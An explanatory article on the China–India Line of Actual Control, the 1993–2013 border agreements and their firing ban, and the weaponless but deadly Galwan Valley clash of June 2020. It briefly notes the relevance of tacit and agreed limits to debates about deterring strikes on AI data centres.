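# The Galwan Valley clash of 2020, the no-firing rules on the China–India border, and limits on strikes against AI infrastructure

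## Where do Indian and Chinese troops face each other, and what is a tacit limit?

India and China share a long border in the Himalayas and have never settled where it runs. They fought a war over it in 1962, and their soldiers have patrolled it ever since. On the night of 15 June 2020, the two armies fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan Valley, in the Indian-held region of Ladakh. Twenty Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died, and by both armies' accounts nobody fired a shot. The two governments had signed a series of border agreements from 1993 onwards, one of which restricts firing near the border. The clash is a rare case of nuclear-armed rivals killing each other's soldiers while holding back the deadlier weapons available to them.

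### The line and its three sectors

Indian and Chinese troops face each other across the Line of Actual Control (LAC), the undemarcated line that separates Indian-held from Chinese-held territory. The phrase goes back to a 1959 letter from China's premier, Zhou Enlai, to India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. Each country claims land on the other's side of the LAC. They also disagree about where parts of the LAC lie, and this second disagreement brings their patrols face to face.

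India and China disagree even on the length of the border. Sanjay Kulkarni, a retired Indian general who commanded troops on its eastern part, said in an interview that India counts 3,488 kilometres and China about 2,000 (Rana, 2026, *Face-offs with PLA not new, but we must be alert*).

The western sector, which includes Galwan, divides Ladakh from Xinjiang and western Tibet. The dispute here is over Aksai Chin, a high plateau of about 38,000 square kilometres that China holds and India claims. India follows the Johnson Line, a British-era boundary that puts the plateau in India, while China follows the Macartney-MacDonald Line of 1899, which puts it in China. Wortzel (2003), in *Concentrating Forces and Audacious Action*, a history of the 1962 war that relies on Chinese military accounts, explains that China would not give way because in 1956 it had begun building a road across the plateau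 from Xinjiang to Tibet. Some 180 of the road's 1,200 kilometres crossed land that India claimed, and China had no other developed road between the two regions along that border.

The middle sector, where the Indian states of Himachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand meet western Tibet, is the shortest and the least disputed. Even so, according to Wortzel, official Indian maps marked this stretch "not stipulated" until 1950.

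In the eastern sector, the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh faces south-eastern Tibet, and China claims about 90,000 square kilometres on the Indian side. India's position rests on the McMahon Line, which a British official drew during a conference at Simla in 1913–14. China has never recognised the line, arguing that its delegate did not sign the treaty. According to Kulkarni, the two sides also disagree about where the line would run. India says it follows the crest of the mountains. Chinese officials reply that they do not accept the line, and that if they did, it would run along the valley floor, which would put the whole range in China.

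India and China tried for a while to mark the line where their armies stand, even though they could not agree on a boundary. India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, gave the Indian version in a speech to parliament three months after Galwan, published as *Text of Raksha Mantri Shri Rajnath Singh's Statement in Lok Sabha* (2020). He said the two sides worked on clarifying the LAC from the late 1990s until 2003, and then China lost interest. He acknowledged that there was "no common perception of the entire LAC". In October 2026 a spokesman for the Indian foreign ministry said the two sides had agreed to discuss ways to improve understanding of the LAC "in appropriate areas", according to IANS's *Border situation gets disturbed when Chinese forces diverge from established patrolling patterns* (2026).

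### How patrols produce face-offs

*Impasse at the LAC* (Mehta, 2023) counts roughly a dozen stretches where the two countries disagree about the LAC. On each stretch, Indian and Chinese maps show different lines, with a strip of ground between them. *Diplomacy, Sanctions, and Military Might* (Joshi, 2025) describes how both armies patrolled up to the line they claimed until 2020. A patrol that reached its own side's line had therefore, in the other army's view, crossed the LAC. India counts hundreds of Chinese transgressions each year, according to Mehta.

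Most patrols end without incident. Soldiers on this border call it a face-off when two patrols meet and neither withdraws at once. Kulkarni said he had handled such encounters in Arunachal Pradesh in the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s. In his account, the Chinese patrol settles at a spot and the Indians pitch their tents opposite. The Chinese may stay seven to ten days, as long as their rations last. "There is no firing and no abuse," he said. Both sides leave after officers talk or when winter arrives. Local commanders also hold scheduled meetings four times a year, where they discuss matters such as stray yaks and shifted cairns.

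In a larger case, the two countries disagreed about where the LAC ran. On the night of 15 April 2013, about fifty Chinese soldiers put up tents at Raki Nala, a dry riverbed some 5,000 metres up in northern Ladakh. India considered the site 19 kilometres inside its side of the LAC, and Indian troops camped a few hundred metres away. Mehta reports that when Indian officers asked the Chinese to leave, they produced a 1959 map that placed the area on China's side. A spokeswoman in Beijing said the troops had never crossed the line. Both sides removed their camps after about three weeks, on terms that neither government published.

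Face-offs of this kind still happen. Outlook India's *India, China Hold 10-Day Military Talks To Ease Tensions Along Arunachal Border* (2026) reported in November 2026 that senior commanders had just held nearly ten days of talks on the eastern sector.

### From the 1962 war to Sumdorong Chu

Before the quiet routine that Kulkarni remembers, patrols exchanged fire at Longju in the east in August 1959 and at the Kongka Pass in the west that October. Historians are unsure who shot first. China then proposed that both armies pull back 20 kilometres. India did not take up the offer, and China suspended its own patrols within 20 kilometres of the line. India later adopted what it called the forward policy and set up outposts in contested areas. China's army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), ordered its troops not to open fire first. Mao Zedong's guidance in July 1962, in Wortzel's translation,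 was "Never make a concession, but try your best to avert bleeding".

Three months later, on 20 October 1962, China attacked. The war ended on 21 November, when China declared a unilateral ceasefire and pulled its troops back. Kudaisya's *Beyond the 'Himalayan Pearl Harbor'* reports that India acknowledged 1,383 dead, 1,696 missing and 3,968 captured. According to PLA records, China suffered a little over 2,000 casualties.

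The next serious fighting came in 1967 on the border between Tibet and Sikkim, then an Indian protectorate. The Indian defence minister gave the fullest official account in the Parliament of India's *Written Answers* (1967), and he naturally blamed China. On 11 September, Indian soldiers were strengthening a barbed-wire fence at the Nathu La pass when an argument broke out. Chinese troops opened fire with small arms and then artillery, the Indians fired back, and the exchange lasted until 14 September. On 1 October, a hand-to-hand fight at nearby Cho La escalated to mortar fire. A Chinese soldier bayoneted an Indian in a scuffle over a position, and an Indian sentry bayoneted two Chinese soldiers. Chinese troops then opened fire with machine-guns, recoilless guns and mortars, and the Indians returned fire until 4.15 in the afternoon.

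India lost 88 killed and 163 wounded in the two battles. The minister estimated that about 340 Chinese troops were killed or wounded. Later writers often give a similar number as the death toll, and The Hindu repeats estimates of 400 Chinese dead, which looks too high if the minister was roughly right. U.S. officials worried because small incidents had also preceded the 1962 war. *How the U.S. viewed the 1967 Sikkim skirmishes between India and China* (Madan, 2017) found that the clashes appeared in President Johnson's daily brief on four days in September. The fighting did not spread beyond Sikkim.

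On 20 October 1975, Chinese soldiers shot dead four members of an Indian patrol at Tulung La, a remote pass in Arunachal Pradesh. Many accounts overlook this and call 1967 the last time anyone fired on the border. India said the patrol was ambushed on Indian soil. China said the patrol had crossed the LAC and fired at a Chinese post, and that its own troops had acted in self-defence. An Indian intelligence officer told American diplomats that the Chinese had built stone walls on India's side of the pass and fired several hundred rounds from behind them. According to UCDP, a Swedish university programme that counts deaths in armed conflict, no later confrontation on this border killed anyone until 2020.

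The hardest test in those 45 years came at Sumdorong Chu, a stream near Tawang in Arunachal Pradesh. An Indian intelligence team had camped there in the summers of 1984 and 1985, and in June 1986 the Indians found Chinese troops there. *Lessons from Somdurong Chu Incident*, from IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi, describes how the Chinese force grew from about 40 soldiers to 240, with a helipad. India offered not to reoccupy the spot the next summer if China left, but China refused. In October India flew in a brigade by helicopter to occupy the ridges above the stream. China moved up 20,000 troops, and India had almost 50,000 in the state. China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, sent word through the American defence secretary that it was time to teach India a lesson.

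Neither side fired, and a visit to Beijing by India's foreign minister in May 1987 eased the tension. In August the local commanders agreed to move their posts apart, but the dispute took far longer to resolve fully. ThePrint counts nine years from start to finish, without bloodshed. Joshi (2017), in *Operation Falcon*, credits India's show of force with opening the way to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's visit to Beijing in 1988 and to the first border agreement in 1993. That is an Indian analyst's reading, and the diplomacy of 1987 may deserve as much credit.

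### Nuclear weapons on both sides

China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, three months before the clash at Nathu La. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. Both governments promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict, a policy known as no first use. India, however, reserves the right to answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons.

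Neither China nor India keeps its nuclear arsenal ready for immediate launch. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026. They think that China stores the vast majority apart from their launchers and may have deployed up to 34. The Wire (2026), citing the same yearbook, puts India's total at 190 warheads, 12 of them deployed.

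Shooting deaths on the border stopped after 1975, more than two decades before India tested a nuclear weapon. Nuclear arsenals may well have strengthened the habit of restraint later, but they can hardly have started it.

### Agreed limits and tacit limits

An *agreed limit* is a restriction on fighting that rivals have written down or openly accepted, such as the ban on opening fire within two kilometres of the LAC, which India and China signed in 1996. A *tacit limit* is a restriction that each rival keeps, without an explicit agreement, because it expects the other to keep it. One plausible example is that neither side fired at Sumdorong Chu in 1986, ten years before the ban.

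A tacit limit on shooting is plausible here but not proven, because such a limit is unwritten and has to be inferred from conduct. Years without shooting are weak evidence on their own. India did not monitor the Sumdorong Chu area until 1980, so some of the calm after 1975 was due to soldiers never meeting. The winter of 1986–87 is better evidence, because both armies then had large forces within range of each other during a dispute. One army's restraint is not enough to make a tacit limit. The PLA's order in the early 1960s not to fire first applied only to its own troops, and it lapsed when China's leaders decided on war.

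When a limit is written down, a government can cite the text if its rival oversteps. In his 2020 speech, Singh cited the 1993 and 1996 agreements and accused China of breaking them by massing troops. A tacit limit provides no such text, and the rival can deny that the limit ever existed.

Limits also differ in what they restrict. A *weapon rule* covers the means soldiers may use, such as a ban on guns in a face-off. A *target rule* covers what they may attack, as when two states promise to spare each other's nuclear power stations. Either kind can be tacit or agreed, and a tacit rule can become an agreed one, as happened on the LAC when the two governments put an existing habit into a treaty.

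These distinctions have recently started to matter to people who study threats against AI projects. Some of them expect rival powers to deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, a claim known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Threatening to wreck a rival's data centres is safer if the fighting that follows can be kept limited.

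## What do the border agreements of 1993 to 2013 forbid?

India and China have signed four agreements on how their troops should behave near the LAC. In the 1993 agreement they renounced force. In 1996 they added confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of exercises, to reduce the fear of surprise. A 2005 protocol explains how to apply the 1996 measures, and a 2013 border defence agreement deals mostly with patrols and contacts between the armies.

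The 1996 agreement bans firing near the LAC, but none of the four texts stops a soldier from carrying a rifle on patrol. The later rules for face-offs forbid all force, including the use of clubs and fists, and the 2005 protocol does not mention firearms. The common summary of these texts as a ban on guns is therefore misleading. Firstpost, an Indian news site, reported, for example, that the 1996 agreement barred both sides from using firearms against each other, and International Crisis Group's *Thin Ice in the Himalayas* (2023) urges both governments to build on "the ban on firearms".

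### 1993: no force, and a line to settle later

In Brookings' *Pacifying the Border* (2016), Shivshankar Menon, the Indian diplomat who steered the 1993 agreement, describes how it began. In 1992 he thought India and China were too far apart to settle their boundary, but he expected China's leaders to accept a calm border because the Tiananmen protests and the Soviet collapse had given them more pressing worries. India therefore proposed to separate the boundary, where each state's sovereignty ends, from the border, where the two armies actually stood. Both countries would keep the peace on the border while the boundary stayed in dispute.

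The two governments disagreed about where the armies stood. China wanted the text to refer to the "LAC of 7 November 1959", the date of Zhou's letter to Nehru. India had never accepted that line. Menon recalls India complaining that it was a disconnected series of points that could be joined up in many ways. India held that any such line should follow the positions of 8 September 1962, before the Chinese attack. According to *India's negotiations with China*, an extract from a book by Gokhale, a former Indian foreign secretary, the negotiators got round this disagreement by leaving out the date and promising to clarify the line wherever necessary.

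Swaran Singh, in *Three Agreements and Five Principles Between India and China*, reprints the agreement that the two governments signed in Beijing on 7 September 1993. In Article I, they promise not to use or threaten force against each other "by any means". They also promise to respect the Line of Actual Control (LAC), and troops who cross it must pull back as soon as the other side cautions them. Article II commits both countries to reduce their forces along the line to ceilings they would set later. Under Article VI, the agreement's references to the LAC do not affect either country's territorial claims.

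### 1996: the firing ban and the articles around it

The 1996 agreement is longer and much more specific. India and China signed it in New Delhi on 29 November 1996 and exchanged ratifications the following August. Its broadest promise is in Article I, which bars either side from using its military capability against the other and bars troops in the border areas from attacking or threatening the other side.

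Article III lists the heavy weapons that the two sides should reduce or limit under the ceilings: tanks, infantry combat vehicles, guns of 75 millimetres or more, mortars of 120 millimetres or more, and missiles. Rifles and pistols are not on the list, though the two sides could add other weapons by agreement. The article sets no figures for the ceilings.

Articles IV and V cover military exercises and aircraft. Both sides should avoid exercises of more than one division, about 15,000 troops, close to the LAC. If one side holds one anyway, its main force must not face the other country. Exercises of more than a brigade, about 5,000 troops, require advance notice. Combat aircraft, including armed helicopters and reconnaissance planes, must stay ten kilometres from the line unless the side flying them gives details beforehand. Unarmed helicopters and transport planes may fly up to the line.

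The first paragraph of Article VI forbids either side to open fire within two kilometres of the LAC. The same sentence forbids blasting, using hazardous chemicals, hunting with guns or explosives, and causing "biodegradation", which presumably means damage to the environment. The next two paragraphs require notice before blasting for construction work, and care that stray bullets do not land across the line. The firing ban covers shooting at a patrol as well as shooting at game, so it is wider than the safety rule for two armies stationed close together that these other provisions suggest. Its only exception is for routine practice on small-arms ranges. It has none for self-defence, and after Galwan, Indians argued over whether it bound soldiers under attack.

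The fourth paragraph of Article VI covers face-offs separately. When troops meet face to face, they must show self-restraint and take all necessary steps to avoid escalation, and the two sides must consult at once. The paragraph does not mention weapons.

The two governments concede in Article X that some of these provisions cannot work fully until they share an understanding of where the LAC runs. They agree to speed up its clarification and to exchange maps of the whole line "as soon as possible". Article XII lets either government leave the agreement on six months' written notice.

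### 2005 and 2013: rules for face-offs

The 1996 text told soldiers in a face-off to restrain themselves without explaining how. The protocol of 11 April 2005, which India's Ministry of External Affairs has published in full, supplies a drill in Article IV:

1. Both sides stop what they are doing, advance no further and return to their bases at the same time.
2. Both inform their headquarters and, if necessary, consult through border meetings or diplomats.
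3. Throughout the face-off, neither side uses force or threatens to use it.
4. Both treat each other with courtesy, avoid provocation and leave no marks or signs on the spot.

Patrols also hold up banners telling the other side that it is on Indian or Chinese territory and should turn back. International Crisis Group traces this custom to the 2005 protocol, but the published text contains no reference to banners.

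The drill applies to armed soldiers. In June 2020 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that troops on border duty always carry arms, especially when leaving their posts. The Morung Express' *Bound by agreements, Indian soldiers did not use firearms against Chinese troops* also reports him saying that the 1996 and 2005 agreements require them not to use firearms in face-offs. Neither agreement contains such a sentence, but it is a fair summary of the two together, since firing at someone is plainly a use of force.

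India and China signed the 2013 agreement on 23 October, six months after the stand-off at Raki Nala. In the text that Indian Defence Review printed, Article VI forbids each side to "follow or tail" the other's patrols in areas where the two disagree about the LAC. Article VIII is the only clause in the four texts that deals with gunfire and face-offs together. It requires troops in a face-off in those same areas to show maximum self-restraint, use no force or threats, and "prevent exchange of fire or armed conflict".

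Either government can end the 1996 agreement alone with six months' notice, and the 2005 protocol lapses with it. The 2013 agreement ends only if both consent, and the 1993 agreement has no exit clause. A government that left the 1996 agreement would therefore no longer be bound by the two-kilometre firing ban or the four-step drill, but its promises of 1993 and 2013 not to use force would still stand.

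### One face-off, worked through

Suppose that Indian and Chinese maps show the LAC one kilometre apart on some high plateau. Ten Indian soldiers set out for the line on India's map and ten Chinese soldiers for the line on China's. They meet in the middle with rifles slung. Each patrol can accuse the other of overstepping the LAC, but nobody has broken a rule about weapons. What happens next could break one rule or several:

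| What a soldier does | 1996 firing ban (Article VI) | 2005 face-off drill (Article IV) |
|---|---|---|
| Pitches a tent and stays | Not covered | Breaks the duty to return to base |
| Paints his country's name on a rock | Not covered | Breaks the ban on marks |
| Aims a rifle without firing | Not covered | Breaks the ban on threats |
| Beats an opponent with a club | Not covered | Breaks the ban on force |
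| Fires a warning shot into the air | Breaks it | Breaks the ban on provocation, and probably the ban on threats |

As the last two rows show, the firing ban covers a warning shot that hurts nobody but not a fatal beating. The beating still breaks the 2005 protocol, the 2013 agreement and the 1993 promise not to use force by any means, and it is hard to reconcile with Article I of the 1996 agreement. The Sunday Guardian, an Indian newspaper, argues that China exploited India's restraint about firing by using other weapons. If so, China exploited a gap in the most specific rule but still broke the general ones.

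A ban on firing is probably also easier to keep than a ban on force. A shot is loud and unmistakable, and a soldier knows whether he has fired. Pushing is hard to distinguish from shoving, and afterwards each side can insist that the other shoved first.

If the two lines are instead ten kilometres apart, patrols that meet halfway are five kilometres from each, outside the two-kilometre zone on both maps. Read literally, the 1996 ban does not cover them. The same problem arose in 2013 at Raki Nala, where, by India's account, the Chinese tents were 19 kilometres inside its side of the LAC. On India's own map, the firing ban therefore did not cover the camp. The face-off rules of 2005 and 2013 do cover such cases, because they apply at any distance from the line. Jaishankar's version of the rule also covers them, because it applies to face-offs.

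### What the texts leave out

No agreement fixes the line from which the two kilometres are measured. In 1993 the two governments left "effective verification measures" to later talks. Under the 1996 agreement, a side that doubts the other's conduct may ask for clarification through diplomats. If one side alleges that a military aircraft has crossed the LAC, the accused side investigates itself, and the 2005 protocol gives it four weeks to report. The agreements provide for no inspectors, penalties or outside arbitrator. An injured government can protest, retaliate in another field or give notice that it is withdrawing.

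The texts also have no list of permitted weapons. Article III names types of heavy weapons for later reduction, and Article VI restricts firing, but neither covers what a soldier may bring to a face-off. The general ban on force covers the use of clubs, stones and spiked rods, but carrying one without using it breaks no express rule unless the other side counts it as a provocation.

Face-offs stayed short partly because of understandings that were not in the texts. Hooda (2023), in *Stabilising the Line of Actual Control*, describes a commitment not to post troops permanently or build in disputed areas, even though both armies patrolled there. None of the four texts has a clause against building. The 2005 protocol requires patrols to return home after a face-off, which in practice rules out camping, but it doesn't apply if one side builds a road or hut unobserved, because no face-off occurs.

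### The ceilings and the maps

India and China never agreed on the force ceilings. Gokhale (2023), in *Stabilizing the Border*, reports that their experts exchanged preliminary views in 1994 and 1995 but could not agree on what "mutual and equal security" meant. Chinese troops stand on a plateau with good roads, while Indian troops have to climb to their positions and take longer to reinforce. India therefore told China that there could be no parity, and the 1996 text lists terrain, roads and reinforcement time among the factors that should shape the ceilings. Gokhale finds no sign of serious talks on reductions after 1998. By late 2023 each side had more than 50,000 troops in the western sector alone.

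In August 1995 the two sides agreed to dismantle the four border posts that stood closest together. Swaran Singh, writing not long afterwards, credited the 1993 agreement with "actual disarmament", but that phrase is too strong for the removal of four posts.

The exchange of maps went further, but the two sides never finished it. They began with the middle sector, where they disagreed least. A minister told the Parliament of India that experts had exchanged maps of it in Beijing on 13 and 14 November 2000 and would next compare them. According to Gokhale's book, that exchange was completed in March 2002. In June 2002 the two sides showed each other their maps of the western sector but did not exchange them. They never showed each other maps of the eastern sector. The exercise lapsed in the spring of 2003, and that June the two governments turned to political talks on the whole boundary.

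International Crisis Group blames exaggerated claims on both sides for the failure. Each government had a reason to exaggerate, because a map might become the baseline for every later dispute and a modest one could lose it land. Gokhale mentions a press report that the brief showing of maps in 2002 revealed many more points of disagreement in the west than either side had expected. China reportedly also balked when India tried to include the part of Kashmir that Pakistan holds. The Indian foreign ministry, in the Embassy of India in Sweden's *Official Spokesperson's response to queries on the recent media report* (2020), simply blames China, as Rajnath Singh did in parliament. Gokhale knows of no published Chinese work that clearly explains China's motives, so the evidence about them comes almost entirely from the Indian side.

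China's public position has since hardened. The Quint reported in September 2020 that the Chinese foreign ministry considered the LAC perfectly clear and identified it as the line of 7 November 1959. India replied that it had never accepted that line, and that China's claim contradicted China's promises to clarify the LAC. India's second point is strong, because in 1996 both governments promised to exchange maps of their "respective perceptions" of the LAC, which would have been pointless if they already agreed on one line.

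The work has nominally restarted. Xinhua's *China-India boundary meeting reaches 8-point consensus* (2026) reports that at talks in Beijing in August 2026, the two governments assigned boundary delimitation to an expert group, which must first agree on its own terms of reference. Delimitation is a bigger job than clarifying the LAC. Open Magazine's *Beyond the LAC* (2026) explains that it means using maps to agree where the boundary itself should run, before anyone marks it on the ground. The two sides have so far only held discussions on the LAC itself.

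### Did the agreements keep the peace?

Indian officials who worked with the agreements make a good case for them. Gokhale says the drills for handling face-offs prevented any major stand-off between 1993 and 2013. Hooda, a retired lieutenant general, says that when patrols met in disputed areas in those years, each declared that it was on its own territory, and then both withdrew peacefully. Hotlines let local commanders arrange a meeting quickly when something went wrong. At the north bank of Pangong Tso, a lake in Ladakh, Indian patrols walked east to a spur called Finger 8 and Chinese patrols came west to Finger 4, so each crossed ground that the other claimed.

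The long run without deaths began in 1975, eighteen years before the first agreement, so the agreements can at most have helped to continue it. Gokhale thinks they worked while the two sides were roughly equal. After 2007–08 China pulled ahead in wealth and roads, took up more forward patrol positions and became less accommodating about the boundary. India counted 213 Chinese transgressions of its version of the LAC in 2011 and 663 in 2019, a rise that Hooda attributes only partly to better surveillance.

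Critics answer that the agreements were defective from the start because they required two armies to respect a line their governments had not agreed on. Manoj Joshi made this case in *Sino-Indian Border Deadlock* (2020), a paper from the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, and argued that China has no desire to carry out the key clause, which requires a mutually accepted LAC. In the 1990s, some sceptics were already dismissing the 1993 and 1996 agreements as good intentions without action, and Swaran Singh granted that they had a point.

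But a demand to fix the line first would probably have produced no agreement. More than thirty years later, India and China have still not agreed on where the LAC runs. Gokhale argues that the likely alternative in 1993 was continued close confrontation along the whole line while India was also fighting insurgents in Punjab and Kashmir. Accepting a vague line in exchange for some calm seems reasonable. The more serious mistake came later, when both governments kept refining the procedures for face-offs but stopped pursuing troop ceilings and maps. Gokhale makes much the same criticism and partly blames India's own priorities.

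The 2013 agreement is the hardest of the four to defend. International Crisis Group found that many Indian experts thought India had signed it under duress. During and after the Raki Nala stand-off, China had pressed for a freeze on troops and construction near the border, and India had refused. Jaishankar, then ambassador in Beijing, told The Hindu that the agreement did not affect India's right to build near the border. Hooda thinks it had little effect in practice. In August 2017 soldiers at Pangong Tso hit one another and threw stones, injuring several, though Hooda mentions no gunfire. By then soldiers were breaking the ban on force but still keeping to the ban on firing.

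Leaving the LAC unclarified also let the dispute spread. In the 1990s the two governments recognised eight disputed areas along the line. Patrols increased and better roads let them reach new places, and by Hooda's account the number of disputed areas eventually rose to 23. The Galwan Valley became a disputed area only in 2020.

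## What happened in the Galwan Valley in June 2020?

The Galwan River flows west out of Aksai Chin through a narrow, steep-sided valley and joins the larger Shyok River in Indian-held Ladakh. India places the LAC about five kilometres upstream of that junction, near a bend that the Indian army calls Patrol Point 14, one of the numbered spots its patrols visit. In June 2020 China claimed the whole valley down to the river mouth, which put Patrol Point 14 about five kilometres inside the territory China claimed.

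The river mouth also matters because India's road to Daulat Beg Oldi, an airstrip near the Karakoram Pass, runs past it along the Shyok. India finished the 255-kilometre road in 2019. In the spring of 2020 Indian engineers were building a bridge over the Galwan nearby.

### April to early June

The stand-off began in April, when China diverted troops from an exercise in Tibet towards the border, according to Chadha's *Negotiating the India-China Standoff* (2024), a study for the think tank Carnegie India. In the Centre on Asia and Globalisation's *China-India Brief #264* (2026), Manoj Joshi estimates that 30,000 to 50,000 soldiers moved from Xinjiang to western Tibet. They blocked Indian patrols at six points in Ladakh. Joshi adds that China did not give advance notice of the move, which one of the border agreements required.

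China says the trouble began with Indian construction. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, gave the fullest Chinese account nine days after the clash, saying India had been building roads and bridges "at and across the LAC" in the Galwan Valley since April (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on June 24, 2020*, 2020). The next day, China's ambassador in New Delhi, Sun Weidong, told an Indian news agency that the building had gone on since the beginning of the year (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Chinese Ambassador to India H.E. Sun Weidong gives Interview*, 2020). India does not deny building there but says everything it built was on its own side.

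The first fights broke out outside the Galwan Valley. On the night of 5 May, Indian and Chinese troops fought with fists and stones on the north bank of Pangong Tso, a lake where they had also brawled in 2017. *What are the agreements between India-China that call for restraint*, an explainer from the Indian fact-checking site Factly, reports that 72 soldiers were injured. A few days later, about 150 men fought at Naku La, a pass in Sikkim about 1,200 kilometres to the south-east. India counted four Indian and seven Chinese soldiers injured there.

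The face-off at Galwan began in the same week. Zhao said that Indian troops crossed the LAC in the early hours of 6 May. In an earlier statement, reprinted in IBTimes India's *China shares its version what happened Galwan Valley full statement*, he accused them of putting up fortifications and barricades. India says Chinese troops began obstructing its normal patrols in the valley in early May. Singh told parliament that Chinese troops also tried to cross the LAC in mid-May at Gogra, on the north bank of Pangong Tso, and at Kongka La, where patrols had exchanged fire in 1959.

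Local officers could not settle all this, so China suggested a meeting between the senior commanders for the area. The head of India's XIV Corps, based at Leh, and the head of China's South Xinjiang Military District met on 6 June. Chadha points out that officers of that rank had never met on this border before. India described the atmosphere as "cordial and positive", and China described the meeting in equally friendly terms.

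A partial pull-back followed. Sun said that the situation was easing after the meeting and that India had agreed to withdraw its men and demolish what they had built, "and so they did". When the Indian army announced the clash, it also said that the two sides had been de-escalating when the fight broke out. They still disagreed about one Chinese post near Patrol Point 14. China says that the commanders had agreed to the post and that India then demanded its removal. Indian officers told reporters that the Chinese had taken the post down and put it up again.

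### The night of 15 June

No neutral witness saw the fighting. The fullest accounts, by Indian journalists who interviewed unnamed officers, differ on details such as the timing and the number of men. In outline, Colonel Santosh Babu, who commanded the 16th battalion of the Bihar Regiment, led a few dozen soldiers up the valley that evening to check whether the post had gone. It was still there. An argument turned into a fist fight, and the Indians pulled down the Chinese tents. Both sides sent for reinforcements. After dark a much larger fight began, which eventually involved up to 600 men. Babu was among the first to die.

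*High stakes in the Himalayas*, from the Australian broadcaster ABC, also reports that the clash began when an Indian patrol tried to tear down temporary Chinese structures on ground that India claims. The two sides then fought for six hours in sub-zero temperatures, more than 4,000 metres above sea level.

The location probably contributed as much as the weapons to many of the deaths. The men fought in near-total darkness on narrow ledges above a fast, icy river. Some slipped or went over the edge in the crush, and some landed in the water. On the afternoon of 16 June the Indian army announced three deaths, those of Babu and two soldiers. That evening it added seventeen more men, who had been critically injured and then exposed to the cold. Seventeen of the twenty had therefore survived the initial blows and falls. Thin air, wet clothes and a long, dark evacuation would all have reduced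 their chances of survival. The army has not published a breakdown of the causes of death, so it is impossible to say how many would have survived the same injuries on lower, warmer ground.

China later named four of its soldiers who were killed in the clash. One of them also died in the river, while crossing it to help the others.

A ban on firing evidently does little to limit deaths in a fight like this. Twenty Indians died in the 2020 clash, although neither side fired a shot, compared with four shot dead by Chinese soldiers at Tulung La in 1975.

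### Prisoners and talks

By the end of the night, Chinese forces held ten Indian soldiers, four of them officers. China released them on the evening of 18 June, after generals from the two sides had met near the site. Neither government has been open about the captures. India's foreign ministry said on the day of the release that no Indian troops were missing in action, which did not rule out that some were prisoners. Zhao told reporters on 19 June that, as far as he knew, China was not holding any Indians. V. K. Singh, an Indian minister and former army chief, said that India had also captured and returned Chinese soldiers. China has not confirmed this.

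Talks resumed almost at once. The two foreign ministers, S. Jaishankar and Wang Yi, spoke by telephone on 17 June. The senior commanders met again on 22 and 23 June, and a joint committee of diplomats and officers met on 24 June. Both sides said they would carry out the commanders' agreement of 6 June, though they disagreed about its terms. Commercial satellite images of the valley from 22 June appeared to show new Chinese structures near the site of the clash.

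### What the soldiers fought with

There is good evidence that nobody fired. Liu's *South China Morning Post* explainer, *Why are Indian and Chinese soldiers fighting with fists, sticks and rocks?*, reported that neither side used firearms or explosives, and ABC reported the same. The behaviour of the two governments is more persuasive than any press report. Each spent weeks listing the other's violations of the border agreements, but neither alleged a single bullet wound, which would have been the most damaging accusation either could make.

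It is harder to establish what weapons the soldiers did use. According to press reports summarised by Factly, Chinese soldiers attacked with stones and metal clubs. Indian officers also described batons wrapped in barbed wire. A photograph that circulated worldwide on 18 June showed a pile of iron rods with nails welded to them, and an Indian officer told the BBC that Chinese troops had used these at Galwan. Neither army has officially authenticated it. China's army newspaper made similar accusations in 2021, saying that Indian soldiers had attacked with steel pipes, clubs and stones.

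It seems almost certain that both sides used stones and clubs. The use of nail-studded rods is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only one side.

The rods bear on a further Indian accusation, which Jaishankar made to Wang on 17 June, that the Chinese violence had been premeditated and planned. If the picture is genuine, some Chinese soldiers had prepared for a brawl, because the nails must have been welded on beforehand. But after Pangong Tso and Naku La, any unit on this border had reason to expect a brawl, and preparing for one does not show a plan to kill twenty men. Joshi, who describes China's moves that spring as coercive, still calls the clash "deadly but likely inadvertent". That seems the better reading, and it fits the reconstructions, in which the violence grew in stages as each side sent in more men.

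### How many died

India's casualties are well documented. The army named its twenty dead within days, and their families held public funerals. Liu reports 76 injured, and Indian officials classed 18 of those injuries as serious and 58 as minor.

China gave no figure for its casualties for eight months. When an Indian reporter asked about them two days after the clash, Zhao answered, "I have no information to release here" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on June 17, 2020*, 2020). Rajnath Singh told parliament in September that Indian soldiers had inflicted casualties, but he gave no number either.

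On 19 February 2021 Chinese state media named four Chinese soldiers who had died, according to the defence publisher Janes. Battalion commander Chen Hongjun, Chen Xiangrong and Xiao Siyuan had died fighting, and Wang Zhuoran had died crossing the river. China's Central Military Commission honoured all four, along with Qi Fabao, a regimental commander who had survived a serious head wound.

Several higher figures are in circulation:

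- **35 dead.** An American magazine, *U.S. News & World Report*, published this figure on 16 June 2020. It relied on one unnamed person who was familiar with an American intelligence assessment. The United States has never released the assessment, and a count made within a day of a night battle in a closed valley can only have been rough.
- **About 40 dead.** V. K. Singh gave this number in June 2020 without showing evidence. The general in charge of India's Northern Command was more careful in an interview in February 2021. He said Indian observers had watched the Chinese carry away more than 60 men on stretchers, and that he could not say how many of them were dead.
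- **45 dead.** The Russian news agency TASS used this number in February 2021, in passing and without a source.
- **41 dead.** The Klaxon, an Australian news site, reported in 2022 that dozens of Chinese soldiers had drowned along with Wang. It drew on a group of social-media researchers, who had collected posts by Chinese bloggers.

The general's stretcher count is the best of this evidence, because Indian soldiers could have seen the stretchers. But it is a count of casualties, and the number of deaths could be anywhere below it. Some later accounts of the 1967 battles also did not clearly distinguish the two. The clustering of the other figures between 35 and 45 adds little, because nobody has shown that they are independent, and the later ones may repeat the earlier ones.

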